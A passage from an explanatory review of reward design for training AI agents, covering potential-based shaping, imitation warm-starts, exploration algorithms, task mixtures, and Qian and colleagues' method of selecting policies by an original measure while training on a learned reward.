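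### How far better methods relax the conflicts

Designers arguably accept these trade-offs too readily. Potential-based shaping speeds up many learners without changing the best policy, although it has no effect with a group baseline. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell extend the idea to exploration bonuses by treating what the agent knows as part of the state. A bonus based on a potential over states of knowledge cancels out as ordinary shaping does, so it can't mislead a learner that would otherwise do well. Other bonuses can mislead even an optimal learner, as in the noisy-TV problem. The designer still has to decide how much each kind of knowledge is worth, and a poor guess may not help the agent.

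A better starting policy may make a denser reward unnecessary. Wu and colleagues' models solved almost no trips at first (0.1% for the largest and none for the others). The researchers had them imitate 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model, which raised the success rates to between 7% and 20%. If every request had the average rate, the share of groups of eight attempts with no success would fall from about 99% to 17% for the largest model. After this imitation training, the success-only reward finished only 1 to 3.3 points behind the best reward at each model size. A designer might accept that loss for a reward that matches the goal exactly.

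Better exploration helped the weakest model more than any change of reward did. With the semi-sparse reward, standard GRPO brought the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 30.1%. An algorithm that starts extra attempts at points where the model is uncertain reached 37.5%, using about a fifth more computing time. The best result from changing the reward was 34.9%. In the largest model, the same algorithm reached only 58.3%, compared with 62.8% for GRPO. Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less help with exploration, though they tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

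The choice of training tasks mattered even more. With the reward that starts dense, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% when it trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when it trained on a mixture. Partial credit therefore did not make up for a lack of tasks that the model could sometimes complete.

Booth and colleagues' own results also include evidence against changing the reward. Of the 107 rewards they tested with four algorithms, the designer's measure was the best for both PPO and A2C. The experts' additions helped only the other two algorithms.

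A designer can also use one function to train the agent and another to evaluate it. In Qian and colleagues' method, the designer supplies a measure of overall performance, and a program learns a reward that approximates it. The agent trains on the learned reward for a while, then the program tests several versions of the policy on the original measure and continues with only the best one. The learned reward can be dense and hard to read, because the program uses the original measure to select the policy. In a driving simulator used for a 2020 competition, this method did better than the winning entry.

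The learned reward can still mislead the agent between tests, and the tests can detect only problems that the original measure covers. The method also requires the designer to know from the start how to measure success, which in many tasks is the hardest part.
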